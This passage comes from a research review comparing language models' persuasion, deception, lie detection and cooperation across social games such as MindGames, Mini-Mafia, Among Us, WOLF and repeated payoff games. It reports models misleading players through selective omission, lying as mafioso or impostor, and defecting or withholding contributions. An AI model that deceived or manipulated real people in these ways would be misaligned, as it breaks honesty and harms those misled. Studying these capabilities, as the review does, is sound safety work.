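| A | – | Faster development | 0 | 1 |
| B | – | Faster development, more trust | 0 | 2 |
| C | Faster development | Less safety | 1 | 0 |

Ben initially prefers C. If Ana only praises A, then A and C tie at 1 and he stays with C. If she tells him everything, he chooses B. She wins by telling him only that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. Ana can't lie in this game, but she makes Ben falsely believe that A is his best option by leaving out the facts about B, so the game tests deception as well as persuasion.

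In the revealed condition, Ana can see what Ben knows and likes. In the hidden condition, she has to ask, and Ben answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. A persuader who reveals facts at random wins at most about 7.5% of games.

In the revealed condition, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games and human players won 22%. In the hidden condition, people won 29%, and o1-preview did not reliably beat the 10% expected by chance. It tended to reveal facts before asking what Ben knew and wanted.

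Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with a later model, o3, and then replaced the program with people. In the second experiment, human targets played a role with assigned preferences. In the third, they used their own. The table shows how often each persuader won:

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
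|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

In the hidden condition, o3 failed to persuade the program but persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, though its leads over them could be due to chance. With people who had assigned preferences, it asked only 0.4 questions and revealed 4.4 facts per game, and still won half the time. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion and planning theory of mind can be separate skills.

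Part of the explanation is that people were more helpful than the program. When the program rated two proposals equally, it stayed with its first choice, while people could switch to the one the persuader wanted without losing anything. People could also say what they wanted without being asked. In games with assigned preferences, the human target ended up with a better proposal than the program would have chosen from the same information 19% of the time, and never with a worse one. Some of these wins look more like coordination than adversarial persuasion, because both players gained.

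Human persuaders also became less careful when their target was a person. Moore and colleagues worked out how the program would have responded to the messages in the second experiment. In the hidden condition, it would have agreed in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. People can evidently plan around a listener's knowledge and wishes, but they don't when the listener is easier to persuade. Language models are therefore not unusual in persuading people without planning theory of mind.

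The results with people are also noisy. The researchers excluded more than 40% of games in the second experiment and more than half in the third because the target's first choice didn't match the target's own preferences. Only 18 to 62 games remained in each condition.

### Missing ability or missing habit

A model that doesn't ask what its target wants may still be able to use the answer. In the 2025 study, o1-preview won about 60% of hidden games after seeing an example of a well-played game, and 80% when each turn offered an explicit choice between asking and revealing. Both figures are close to its score in the revealed condition, which suggests that its main weakness was failing to ask, though each figure comes from only 20 games. The models without reasoning also asked more questions in these versions but did not win more often, so they seem unable to use the answers.

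Hanabi players already know what their partners want and can track what their partners know, so Hanabi is closer to the persuasion game's revealed condition, where o3 did very well. o3 was also among the best of the language models at Hanabi. In the mazes, o3 asked for the information it needed, but there a half-empty map made it obvious that some was missing. Nothing in the hidden condition shows the persuader that it needs to know the target's preferences. So o3 may have much of the partner-modelling ability that coordination requires but not use it when it tries to persuade.

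### Listeners who need a tailored argument

Long lists of facts worked in these experiments, but persuasion may still sometimes require a model of the listener. Most of the listeners were strangers with little at stake, and many probably knew little about the policy. Other targets resemble the program in MindGames. A loan officer with fixed criteria will ignore 35 irrelevant claims and consider only the two that meet the criteria. A rival negotiator may try to use every extra fact against the speaker. To persuade either of them, an agent has to find out what they know and want, as a good teammate does.

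The experiments with debaters provide weak evidence that sheer volume works less well on people who have already heard the facts. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is modest, and even the better-informed listeners were far from immune.

Persuasion may therefore overlap with coordination for some targets and hardly at all for others. If so, a test on casual listeners could underestimate how much the two skills share. Results from one kind of target may also fail to predict which model will do best with another. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade other models and found no clear ranking of the persuaders across settings.

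## Hidden-role games: lying, detecting lies and sharing the truth

Persuasion experiments test a model in one role, but hidden-role games let researchers test the same model as a liar, as a listener who has to decide whom to believe, and as an honest player who knows the truth and has to convince the others. The rules and style of conversation stay the same across roles, so differences in the model's scores are less likely to come from differences between the tests. Lying is also part of the game, so a poor score is less likely to reflect a refusal to lie.

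The best-known hidden-role game is Mafia, also called Werewolf. A few players secretly belong to the mafia and kill someone each night. During the day, the survivors discuss who the killers might be and vote to remove a suspect. SocialGym and the Secret Mafia competition both use hidden-role games, but a full game involves so many decisions that it is hard to tell why a team won. A much smaller version of the game avoids this problem.

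### Three survivors and one vote

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced Mafia to four players, one night and one vote. Their game, Mini-Mafia, has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The software fixes both events, so every game reaches the same situation with three survivors:

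- **The mafioso** has to deceive the villager to avoid arrest.
- **The detective** knows who the mafioso is and has to get the villager to believe it.
- **The villager** knows only its own role and has to work out which of the others is lying.

The three players speak in random order for two rounds and then vote without seeing one another's votes. The software breaks ties at random. If the mafioso gets the most votes, the town wins. Otherwise, the mafia wins. The mafioso and the detective have a strong incentive to vote against each other, so the villager's vote usually decides the game.

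In one published game, GPT-5 Mini played both Bob, the mafioso, and Diana, the detective, while Claude Sonnet 4 played Alice, the villager. In her first reply to Bob, Diana named him as the mafioso. Bob called this suspiciously convenient. Alice wrote that she was leaning toward believing Diana but then voted to arrest Diana, and the mafia won.

Two features make Mini-Mafia especially useful for comparing skills. Each message can have at most 200 characters, so no player can win by listing dozens of facts, the way the models did in the persuasion experiments. The mafioso has no partner, so the deceiving score doesn't measure teamwork between liars.

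### Changing one player at a time

Costa and Vicente measured each skill by changing the model in one role and keeping the other two players fixed. To test deceiving, for example, they had each of ten models play the mafioso while one model played both the detective and the villager. They used five models for the fixed roles: DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Grok 3 Mini and Mistral 7B. They ran 100 games with each combination, so every score is based on 500 games. The experiment had 14,000 games, some of which count towards more than one score.

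They also fitted a formula for p, the mafia's chance of winning:

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing, and v measures how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If the detective is one unit better than the mafioso (m − d = −1), the mafia wins 50% of games when v = 0, about 27% when v = 1, and 12% when v = 2.

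The formula predicted the results of combinations left out of the fitting with 76.6% less squared error than a constant guess, so three numbers per model capture much of what happens in this game. But the formula doesn't require a model's three numbers to be related, so its accuracy doesn't show whether models that lie well also detect lies well.

The published win counts can answer this. The table averages them over the five sets of fixed players and gives the percentage of games each model won in each role:

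| Model | Deceiving (mafioso) | Detecting (villager) | Disclosing (detective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.8 | 71.4 | 70.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37.2 | 71.6 | 72.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.6 | 54.4 | 70.8 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35.4 | 83.6 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32.6 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4 | 57.8 | 74.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.6 | 55.6 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25.2 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
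| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0 | 57.6 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 56.0 | 22.6 |

The columns have different scales. The mafia won only 35% of all games, so a model that wins 36% as the mafioso is about average for that role. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the top four liars are too close to rank.

### Do good liars make good detectives?

If we rank the ten models on deceiving and on disclosing, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, adjusted for the tie between DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4 on disclosing. Models that lie well in this game thus also tend to be good at getting the truth believed, as the shared-competence and shared-core hypotheses predict.

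However, most of this correlation comes from the three smallest models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They take the last three places on disclosing and three of the last four on deceiving. Among the other seven models, the rank correlation is only 0.11. General capability could easily explain this pattern, because very small models may lose track of the game and so do badly at both jobs.

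Seven models are too few to conclude that the skills are separate in capable models, because the 95% confidence interval around 0.11 runs from about −0.7 to 0.8. The interval for all ten models is also wide, from just above 0 to about 0.9.

GPT-5 Mini, the most interesting exception, had the highest disclosing score but ranked sixth on deceiving. DeepSeek scored 11 points higher than GPT-5 Mini on deceiving and 3 points lower on disclosing, so each model seems to be better than the other at one skill (a double dissociation). The deceiving gap is unlikely to be chance, but the disclosing gap could well be.

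### A different prompt, a different ranking

The models' instructions also affect the ranking. Costa and Vicente normally used a prompt of about 800 words on the rules and strategy of Mafia. As a check, they replaced it with a 12-word prompt that included little more than who was playing. In a third version, they kept the short prompt and extended the discussion from two rounds to eight.

The deceiving scores from the normal version had a correlation of 0.5 with those from each of the two short-prompt versions, which had a correlation of 0.6 with each other (all ±0.2). The rankings therefore depend on the prompt, as the paper's text acknowledges, although one caption describes them as highly consistent. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that about one pair of models in three changes order when the prompt changes. Replacing almost the whole prompt is an extreme test,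 so smaller changes might matter less.

This makes it hard to call any model in the table a better liar than its neighbours. It also weakens the evidence for a link between deceiving and disclosing. By the ordinary correlation used in the prompt check, the table's win rates for deceiving and disclosing correlate at 0.76. Success as a liar therefore correlates at least as strongly with success as a detective under the same prompt as it does with success as a liar under another prompt. The two scores may correlate partly because both reflect how well a model handles one particular set of instructions. We also can't use the usual correction for unreliable tests, because a shared prompt can raise the correlation instead of lowering it. Costa and Vicente report the check only for deceiving, so the stability of the other two scores is unknown.

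### Lying well and detecting lies

In Mini-Mafia, Claude Sonnet 4 lied much better than it detected lies. As the mafioso, it won 178 of 500 games, about the same as Grok 3 Mini, which won 177. As the villager, Sonnet won 54% of its games and Grok won 84%. Sonnet's rate is only slightly higher than a villager would get by choosing between the other two players at random. Luck can't explain a gap of 29 points over 500 games each, although a different prompt might reduce it. Across all ten models, the ranks for deceiving and detecting correlate at 0.49.

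Several researchers claim that language models in general are better at lying than at detecting lies. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) make the best-known case in *Among Us*, which uses a text version of the video game of the same name. In the game, five crewmates complete tasks on a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them unnoticed. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to remove.

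Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games in which 18 models played in random combinations. They gave each model a Deception Elo rating based on its results as an impostor and a Detection Elo rating based on its results as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elo than the others but similar Detection Elo. The researchers conclude that frontier models are improving more at deception than at detection.

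Team size could produce much of this pattern even if each model were as good at detecting lies as at telling them. An impostor is one of two players on its team, while a crewmate is one of five and has less influence on the result. Detection ratings would stay closer to the average, so strong models would appear better at deceiving than detecting, and weak models worse. Crewmates can also win by completing their tasks without identifying anyone, so Detection Elo doesn't measure detection alone.

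A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of team size. In 400 games, Llama 3.3 and Phi-4 each played as whole teams of impostors or crewmates. Llama, the larger model, did better as the impostors, and Phi-4 did better as the crewmates. This has the form of a double dissociation, but it involves only two models, and Phi-4 may have just been better at completing tasks.

In a newer experiment with whole teams, by contrast, models that did well as impostors usually also did well as crewmates. For *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a three-dimensional version of *Among Us* in Minecraft for models that process images as well as text. In 1,152 games, each of 12 models played as two impostors against six crewmates run by every model in turn, including itself. The models' win rates in the two roles had a correlation of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from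 about 0.2 to 0.9.

The correlation of 0.71 may have little to do with detecting lies. In an earlier experiment by Ahn and colleagues with two models, crewmates won 105 games, 98 by completing their tasks and only 7 by voting out the impostors. Much of the deception didn't involve talking. The three most successful impostor models pretended to do tasks about 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three least successful. A model that plans and navigates well will do better in both roles, whatever its social skills.

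The software around a model also affects who wins. When GPT-4.1-mini played both sides, the impostors won 60% of games when the crewmates had one set of memory and planning tools, and 25% when they had another.

### Frequent lies are not always good lies

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) built *WOLF*, a test suite based on Werewolf that measures lying and lie detection one statement at a time. They ran 100 eight-player games, each with two werewolves. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players recorded whether they thought it was.

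According to the summary figures, listeners flagged 48% of the statements that were deceptive by the speaker's own account (recall), and 72% of the statements they flagged were deceptive (precision). They judged 52% of all statements correctly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models lie often but are only moderately good at detecting lies.

This compares how often models lie with how well they detect lies. How often a model lies doesn't measure how well it persuades, since a werewolf can lie in every sentence and convince nobody. The precision is also less impressive than it looks. Speakers labelled about 70% of all statements deceptive, so a listener who flagged statements at random would have a precision of about 70%.

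The labels are questionable. Villagers, who have no secret to hide, labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, compared with 76% for the werewolves. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception by werewolves in 31% of turns, while the detailed results cover 324 statements. The published counts of correct and incorrect judgements give an accuracy of 57%, not the reported 52%. *WOLF* is a sensible way to measure the two skills separately, but these results don't establish a gap between them.

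*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) cites the gap from earlier work but does not measure it. Llama 3.2 played every role in the paper's 1,100 games of text-based *Among Us*. Another model, Gemini, classified 91% of the deceptive statements as vague or evasive and only 2% as outright false. Players became more evasive in games with more ejections, but deception had no reliable link to winning.

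The amount of talk didn't predict which side won either, but the crew in *Among Us* won more often when it voted players out. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, longer messages with more facts changed more minds. The *Among Us* agents didn't have many facts to draw on, since the only relevant evidence was what they had seen in the game. The *Among Us* result also comes from a single model, so it can't show whether models that write more persuasively win more often.

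### Model liars and human liars

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compares how well models and people lie, using 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o and 28 games between people. GPT-4-Turbo read the daytime discussions and tried to name the two mafia members in each game. More failures presumably mean the mafia members hid their role better.

| Result | GPT-4o games | Human games |
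|---|---|---|
| Found at least one mafia member | 52% | 59% |
| Expected from random guesses | 38% | 40% |
| Found both | 8% | 13% |
| Expected from random guesses | 2% | 3% |

Kao and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their conclusion that language models deceive better than people. They tested each game once for every day it lasted, using the discussion up to the end of that day, so the percentages come from 111 and 87 overlapping transcripts. A difference of 6 or 7 points could easily be due to chance. Their claim that the result holds regardless of how many days have passed also doesn't fit the fourth-day figures. By then, GPT-4-Turbo found at least one mafia member in 78% of the model games and 62.5% of the human games, although only nine model games and eight human games lasted that long.

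GPT-4o also wrote about 110 words per message, while the people wrote about six. Long, polite messages from honest players may make the mafia harder to spot, even if the mafia members are not especially good at lying. A fairer comparison would put people and models in the same games with the same word limit. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the result is weak evidence about how well the best current models lie.

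### Telling the truth to a doubtful teammate

The detective in Mini-Mafia wants the same outcome as the villager, so sharing what it knows is cooperative in its aim. But the villager doesn't know that they are on the same side, so the detective has to persuade the villager while a rival argues against it.

The mafioso also has to be believed, but with a false message. Both players address the same villager, who hears one accuse the other and has to choose between them. Speaking last raised the mafioso's win rate by 6 points and the detective's by 7, but did not raise the villager's. A high correlation between deceiving and disclosing may therefore show that both depend on persuasion, but it would not show that persuasion and coordination depend on the same skill.

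Deciding to share what a teammate needs to know is a part of disclosing that resembles coordination, and the models differed widely in it. GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round of 99.8% of its games as the detective, while Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of games. A detective that said nothing and voted for the mafioso would still win about half its games if the villager chose at random. Llama won only 23%, so it probably attracted suspicion or voted for the wrong player.

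Llama's low score is therefore partly a failure to share information, while GPT-5 Mini's high score may owe a lot to its habit of speaking up immediately. Waiting can backfire. In one of the longer games, DeepSeek played a detective and held back its evidence to observe the others' reactions. When it named the mafioso, the villager found the late claim suspicious and voted against it.

Results from other tests give a little support to the idea that these skills share a core ability. In Mini-Mafia, Grok 3 Mini was the best detector, the second-best discloser and close to the top at deceiving. It was also among the best language models at Hanabi and did well in the mazes when paired with a copy of itself. But general capability could also explain these results. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) had separate copies of a model play a cooperative game of hints. They found that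 capable models that could guide a partner to a target could also misguide it, though less reliably.

Comparing ordinary Mini-Mafia with a version in which the mafioso stays silent would help separate coordination from persuasion. When the mafioso is silent, the detective only has to recognise what the villager needs to know and say it clearly. In the ordinary game, the mafioso also contradicts the detective. If skill at deceiving correlated with skill at disclosing only in the ordinary game, the shared skill would probably be persuasion. If the correlation remained when the mafioso was silent and general capability was held constant, the case for a skill common to coordination and deception would be much stronger.

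## Repeated payoff games: willingness to cooperate and ability to coordinate

In hidden-role games, a player can fail because it lied badly, argued badly or kept quiet at the wrong moment. Payoff games are much simpler. Players usually can't talk, each picks one of a few options, and a payoff table determines what everyone earns. The same players often meet for several rounds. This simplicity makes it easier to tell whether a model that fails to cooperate is unable or unwilling to do so.

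### Two payoff tables

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, looked closely at two games, each lasting ten rounds. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs:

| | Ben: cooperates | Ben: defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Ana: defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Each player earns 80 points if both cooperate throughout and 50 if both defect throughout. But both know the game ends after round ten, when there is no future goodwill to protect, so each gains by defecting in that round. If both expect this, cooperating in round nine can't build goodwill either, and the same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Choosing to cooperate anyway takes no skill, since anyone can see which option helps the partner, so the game mainly tests willingness to cooperate.

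The other game has the old-fashioned name Battle of the Sexes. Ana prefers football and Ben prefers ballet, but both would rather go together than alone:

| | Ben: football | Ben: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana: ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

There are two good outcomes, and the players have to agree on one. If each generously picks the other's favourite, both earn nothing, so generosity isn't enough. If they choose at random, then in equilibrium each picks their own favourite with a probability of 10/17. They match in only 48% of rounds and earn about 4.1 points each per round, less than the 7 points that either would get by always giving in. Taking turns earns each player an average of 8.5 points per round, or 85 over ten rounds.

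Even this game tests more than coordination skill. If Ana insists on football and Ben always gives in, she earns 100 points and he earns 70, so a stubborn player can do better than one who takes turns.

### A grudge and a refusal to take turns

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023) tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. The paper first appeared in May 2023, and its final version includes no model newer than that year. The models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so they couldn't reason before choosing. The results therefore provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

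The researchers first had the models play 144 two-player games in which each player had two options. They scored each player by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its interest. GPT-4 averaged 0.99 in games with an obvious best outcome for both players, 0.87 in the family that includes the prisoner's dilemma, and 0.80 in the family that includes Battle of the Sexes. Akata and colleagues conclude that models do well when self-interest is enough and worse when they have to coordinate. But two players who take turns perfectly in Battle of the Sexes score only 0.85 each, so 0.80 is better than it looks.

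The games against simple programs are more informative. In the prisoner's dilemma, one program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the rest, earning 90 points to the program's 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated in every round, it would have earned 72 points and the program 82. When the prompt mentioned that the other player might make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again. It was evidently able to cooperate, and the extra information made it more willing to.

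In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 played with a program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 picked its own preferred option every time, so their choices matched in half the rounds. It earned 50 points, when it could have earned 85 by following the pattern. Selfishness can't explain this, because GPT-4 lowered its own score as well as its partner's. GPT-4 could also predict the pattern. When asked for the program's next move, it was right from round five onwards, and from round three when it only watched the game. This is another case of the belief-action gap, in which a model predicts its partner's move correctly but doesn't act on the prediction.

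Akata and colleagues then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own. This raised its match rate with the alternating program from 50% to 80% when GPT-4 was the first player, but the rate with the new prompt was only 30% when it was the second player. Each figure seems to come from a single ten-round game, so none is reliable on its own.

An experiment with 195 people gives better evidence that predicting first helps. Each person played both games with either ordinary GPT-4 or a version that predicted first. In Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often and scored higher with the predicting version. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly and scores did not change reliably.

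Better prediction also made GPT-4 more likely to give in to the other player. When the version that predicted first played ordinary GPT-4, they matched in 19 of 20 rounds, always on the option ordinary GPT-4 preferred. Ordinary GPT-4 earned 190 points over the two games, while the version that predicted first earned 133. As in the naming game, a player that never adapts can get the outcome it prefers without any skill at persuasion.

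### Similar coordination, very different cooperation

In a much larger and newer study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with 51,906 trials in total. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and a separate six measure coordination, including two versions of Battle of the Sexes.

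Affonso compares the spread of scores using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. If coordination scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.042, the coefficient is 0.042 / 0.70 = 0.06. Affonso reports this value for coordination, where scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. The models' published cooperation rates give a coefficient of about 0.5.

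The table shows how often some of the models cooperated overall, and how often they did so right after their partner had cooperated or defected:

| Model | Cooperation rate | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
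| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The overall rates aren't directly comparable because the models faced different partners. Nine of the larger models, including Opus and GPT-5.4, played only against fixed strategies such as "always cooperate" or "copy the partner's last move". The other 16 also played against one another, including against models that hardly ever cooperate. Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the previous rounds, and Haiku's in 50%. If both had faced partners who cooperated half the time, the rates in the table imply that Opus would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds after the first and Haiku in 37%, shrinking the gap between them from 32 points to 12. This correction may be too large, because some strategies respond to cooperation by cooperating,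 so Opus's partners cooperated more partly because Opus did. Differences between partners can't explain why GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, even after its partner had.

Cooperation also changed sharply between model generations. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. In larger models, it rose from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7% against 56.2%). A company that replaces a model with its successor can't assume the new one will be equally cooperative.

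An average cooperation rate also doesn't show why a model cooperates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of cases in round nine but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of cases in the last round. Affonso suggests that Opus treats cooperation as a goal in itself, but notes that the model might just not apply backward induction. Gemini's behaviour looks more like calculated trust-building, which a deceiver could also use.

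Affonso argues that cooperation is unrelated to how hard a model bargains, because models demanded 32 to 51% of the total in bargaining games whatever their cooperation rate. But the most cooperative models never played in the model-against-model games that produced this range. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded less than OpenAI's newest ones, which suggests some connection between cooperation and bargaining.

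### How uniform is coordination skill?

The coordination scores may look more alike than the models' skills are. A model that scores 0.62 fails to match in 38% of rounds, while one that scores 0.85 fails in 15%, which is a big difference for anyone relying on the model. The coefficient of variation also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. With a mean score of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.042, it is 0.06 for successes and 0.14 for failures.

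The score counts any match as a success, even when the joint outcome is poor. In the stag hunt, another coordination game, two players who both hunt a stag earn 4 points each and two who both hunt a hare earn 2 each, but the score treats these outcomes equally. Affonso also includes matching pennies, a zero-sum game with the same structure as the coin-guessing game described earlier. Good players choose at random and match about half the time, so including this game brings competent models' scores closer together without measuring coordination skill.

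The partners may also have made the task too easy. The fixed strategies for Battle of the Sexes and the stag hunt were to always choose one option, always choose the other, or alternate. A model can learn any of these within a few rounds. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with an alternating partner in 2023. Newer models may succeed, but that wouldn't show that they could coordinate equally well with a partner who is also trying to adapt.

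### Reasoning can reduce generosity

Cooperation in payoff games can also fall when a model thinks for longer. Li and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* with a four-player public goods game. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a shared pot, which is doubled and split equally. A contributor gets back only 50 points from its own contribution, so a player always ends up with more by keeping the points. But if everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, compared with 100 if everyone keeps theirs.

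The researchers ran 100 trials per model and compared models from four developers with and without reasoning:

| Developer | Contributions without reasoning | Contributions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96 (GPT-4o) | 20 (o1) |
| Google | 100 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 23 (DeepSeek-V3) | 0 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Anthropic | 99 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93 (the same model with extended thinking) |

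GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps. With 15 steps, it contributed in 33% of trials instead of 96%. In one trial, the steps it wrote included protecting its self-interest, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

In a repeated version, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points out of a possible 4,000 over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points while GPT-4o contributed, but the groups as a whole earned less.

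Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning can work against social intelligence, which they define as an ability. But in the single-round game, o1 seems to have been unwilling rather than unable to cooperate, because it usually found the choice that pays most whatever the others do. The repeated game is harder to interpret. All four o1 players would have earned more if they had all contributed, and a more skilled player might have tried to get the others to join in. But o1 had less reason to invest in future interactions, because the prompt described them as uncertain.

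Reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of rounds without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, though it had cooperated less in the public goods game. One possible explanation is that Affonso's models usually played ten rounds and knew it, so they had a selfish reason to keep their partner's goodwill.

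In Hanabi, reasoning models scored much higher than the other models. So reasoning can make a model better at coordinating but less willing to give. A suite that averages Hanabi with a public goods game could show no change, because the gain in coordination would cancel the loss in giving.

### Comparing cooperation with persuasion

GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate in prisoner's dilemmas may only mean that it prefers to defect, not that it can't cooperate. So even if it turned out to be very persuasive, the two results together wouldn't establish that persuasion and cooperation are separate skills. The same doubt applies to any test suite that includes payoff games, such as SocialGym.

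A simple check is to tell the model that only the pair's total score counts. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then raises the total from 10 points to 16 if the partner cooperates, and makes no difference if the partner defects. A model that still defects against a cooperative partner has probably misunderstood the game. In Battle of the Sexes, football together and ballet together both total 17 points, so the instruction gives the players no reason to prefer either one. They still have to agree on which to choose, and a comparison with persuasion needs to measure their ability to do that.

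Low variation in coordination scores can also make the two skills look less related than they are. Suppose the stable differences between models have a standard deviation of 0.03, and random error has the same standard deviation. The coordination test then has a reliability of 0.5. If a persuasion test has a reliability of 0.8 and the true correlation between the skills is 0.8, the expected correlation between the scores is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.51. If the stable differences had a standard deviation of 0.20 and the error stayed the same, it would be about 0.71. A coordination test that spreads models further apart, as the mazes did, would therefore be more useful.

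## SocialGym: the same ten models on 22 social games

Most of the experiments described so far tested only one of the two skills, each with its own selection of models. *Social Gym and SPARTAN* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tests the same models on SocialGym, a suite of payoff games like the prisoner's dilemma, bluffing games like Liar's Dice and hidden-role games like Werewolf. Each game's rules determine the winner, so nobody has to judge how persuasive or cooperative a conversation was. The first tournament had seven models and 21 games, and a later one had ten models, 22 games and 4,588 episodes (single plays of a game).

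The ten models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-5-mini is the newest and strongest. The others are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. None is as capable as the flagship models tested on the teammate benchmark, so the results may not hold for the systems that most worry risk assessors.

SocialGym rates the models on the Elo scale, with an average of 1000, but fits all the ratings at once to the full set of results instead of updating them after every game. In a game between two teams, it compares each player only with members of the other team. In a free-for-all, it compares every pair of players, and whoever has more points wins the comparison. Eighteen of the games count towards the ratings. SocialGym classes the other four as cooperative and reports win rates for them.

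### Five families of games

The games fall into five families. In normal-form games, players choose moves from a payoff table, usually without talking. Economic games involve dividing or trading resources, and bluffing games involve hidden cards or dice. The hidden-role games include Werewolf and Resistance. The two social strategy games, Survivor and Dead Last, have no secrets, and players try to persuade one another to vote someone out.

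He and colleagues rated the models on each family separately. They also added a scripted player that picks its moves at random, which shows how much better than chance the models are:

| Family | Rated games | Median model's lead over random play (Elo) | Rank correlation with overall rating | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-form | 4 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Economic | 2 | 99 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
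| Bluffing | 4 | 32 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Hidden-role | 6 | 205 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Social strategy | 2 | 121 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The reliabilities come from comparing the rankings in two random halves of each family's episodes. If the bluffing games' ranking differed from the overall ranking only because of noise, its correlation with the overall rating would be about √0.90, or 0.95, but it is 0.47. For the economic games, the expected correlation is about 0.82 and the actual one is 0.04. So the families rank the models differently by more than noise would explain, and the overall rating doesn't show this.

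This is good evidence against using a single score for social capability. But it doesn't show that coordination and persuasion are separate skills, because most of the game families mix cooperation with competition. The normal-form games also barely measure skill for most of these models. A lead of 10 Elo over random play means winning about 51% of the points, compared with 76% for a lead of 205.

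### Ratings by skill

Each game also has labels for the skills it is supposed to exercise, and He and colleagues calculated a separate rating for each label. These are the results for three labels in the seven-model tournament:

| Model | Deception | Persuasion | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1117 | 1119 | 1032 |
| GPT-4o | 1054 | 994 | 1007 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1006 | 1027 | 993 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 997 | 999 | 963 |
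| Qwen3-32B | 964 | 976 | 1024 |
| Qwen3-4B | 950 | 962 | 980 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 909 | 919 | 997 |

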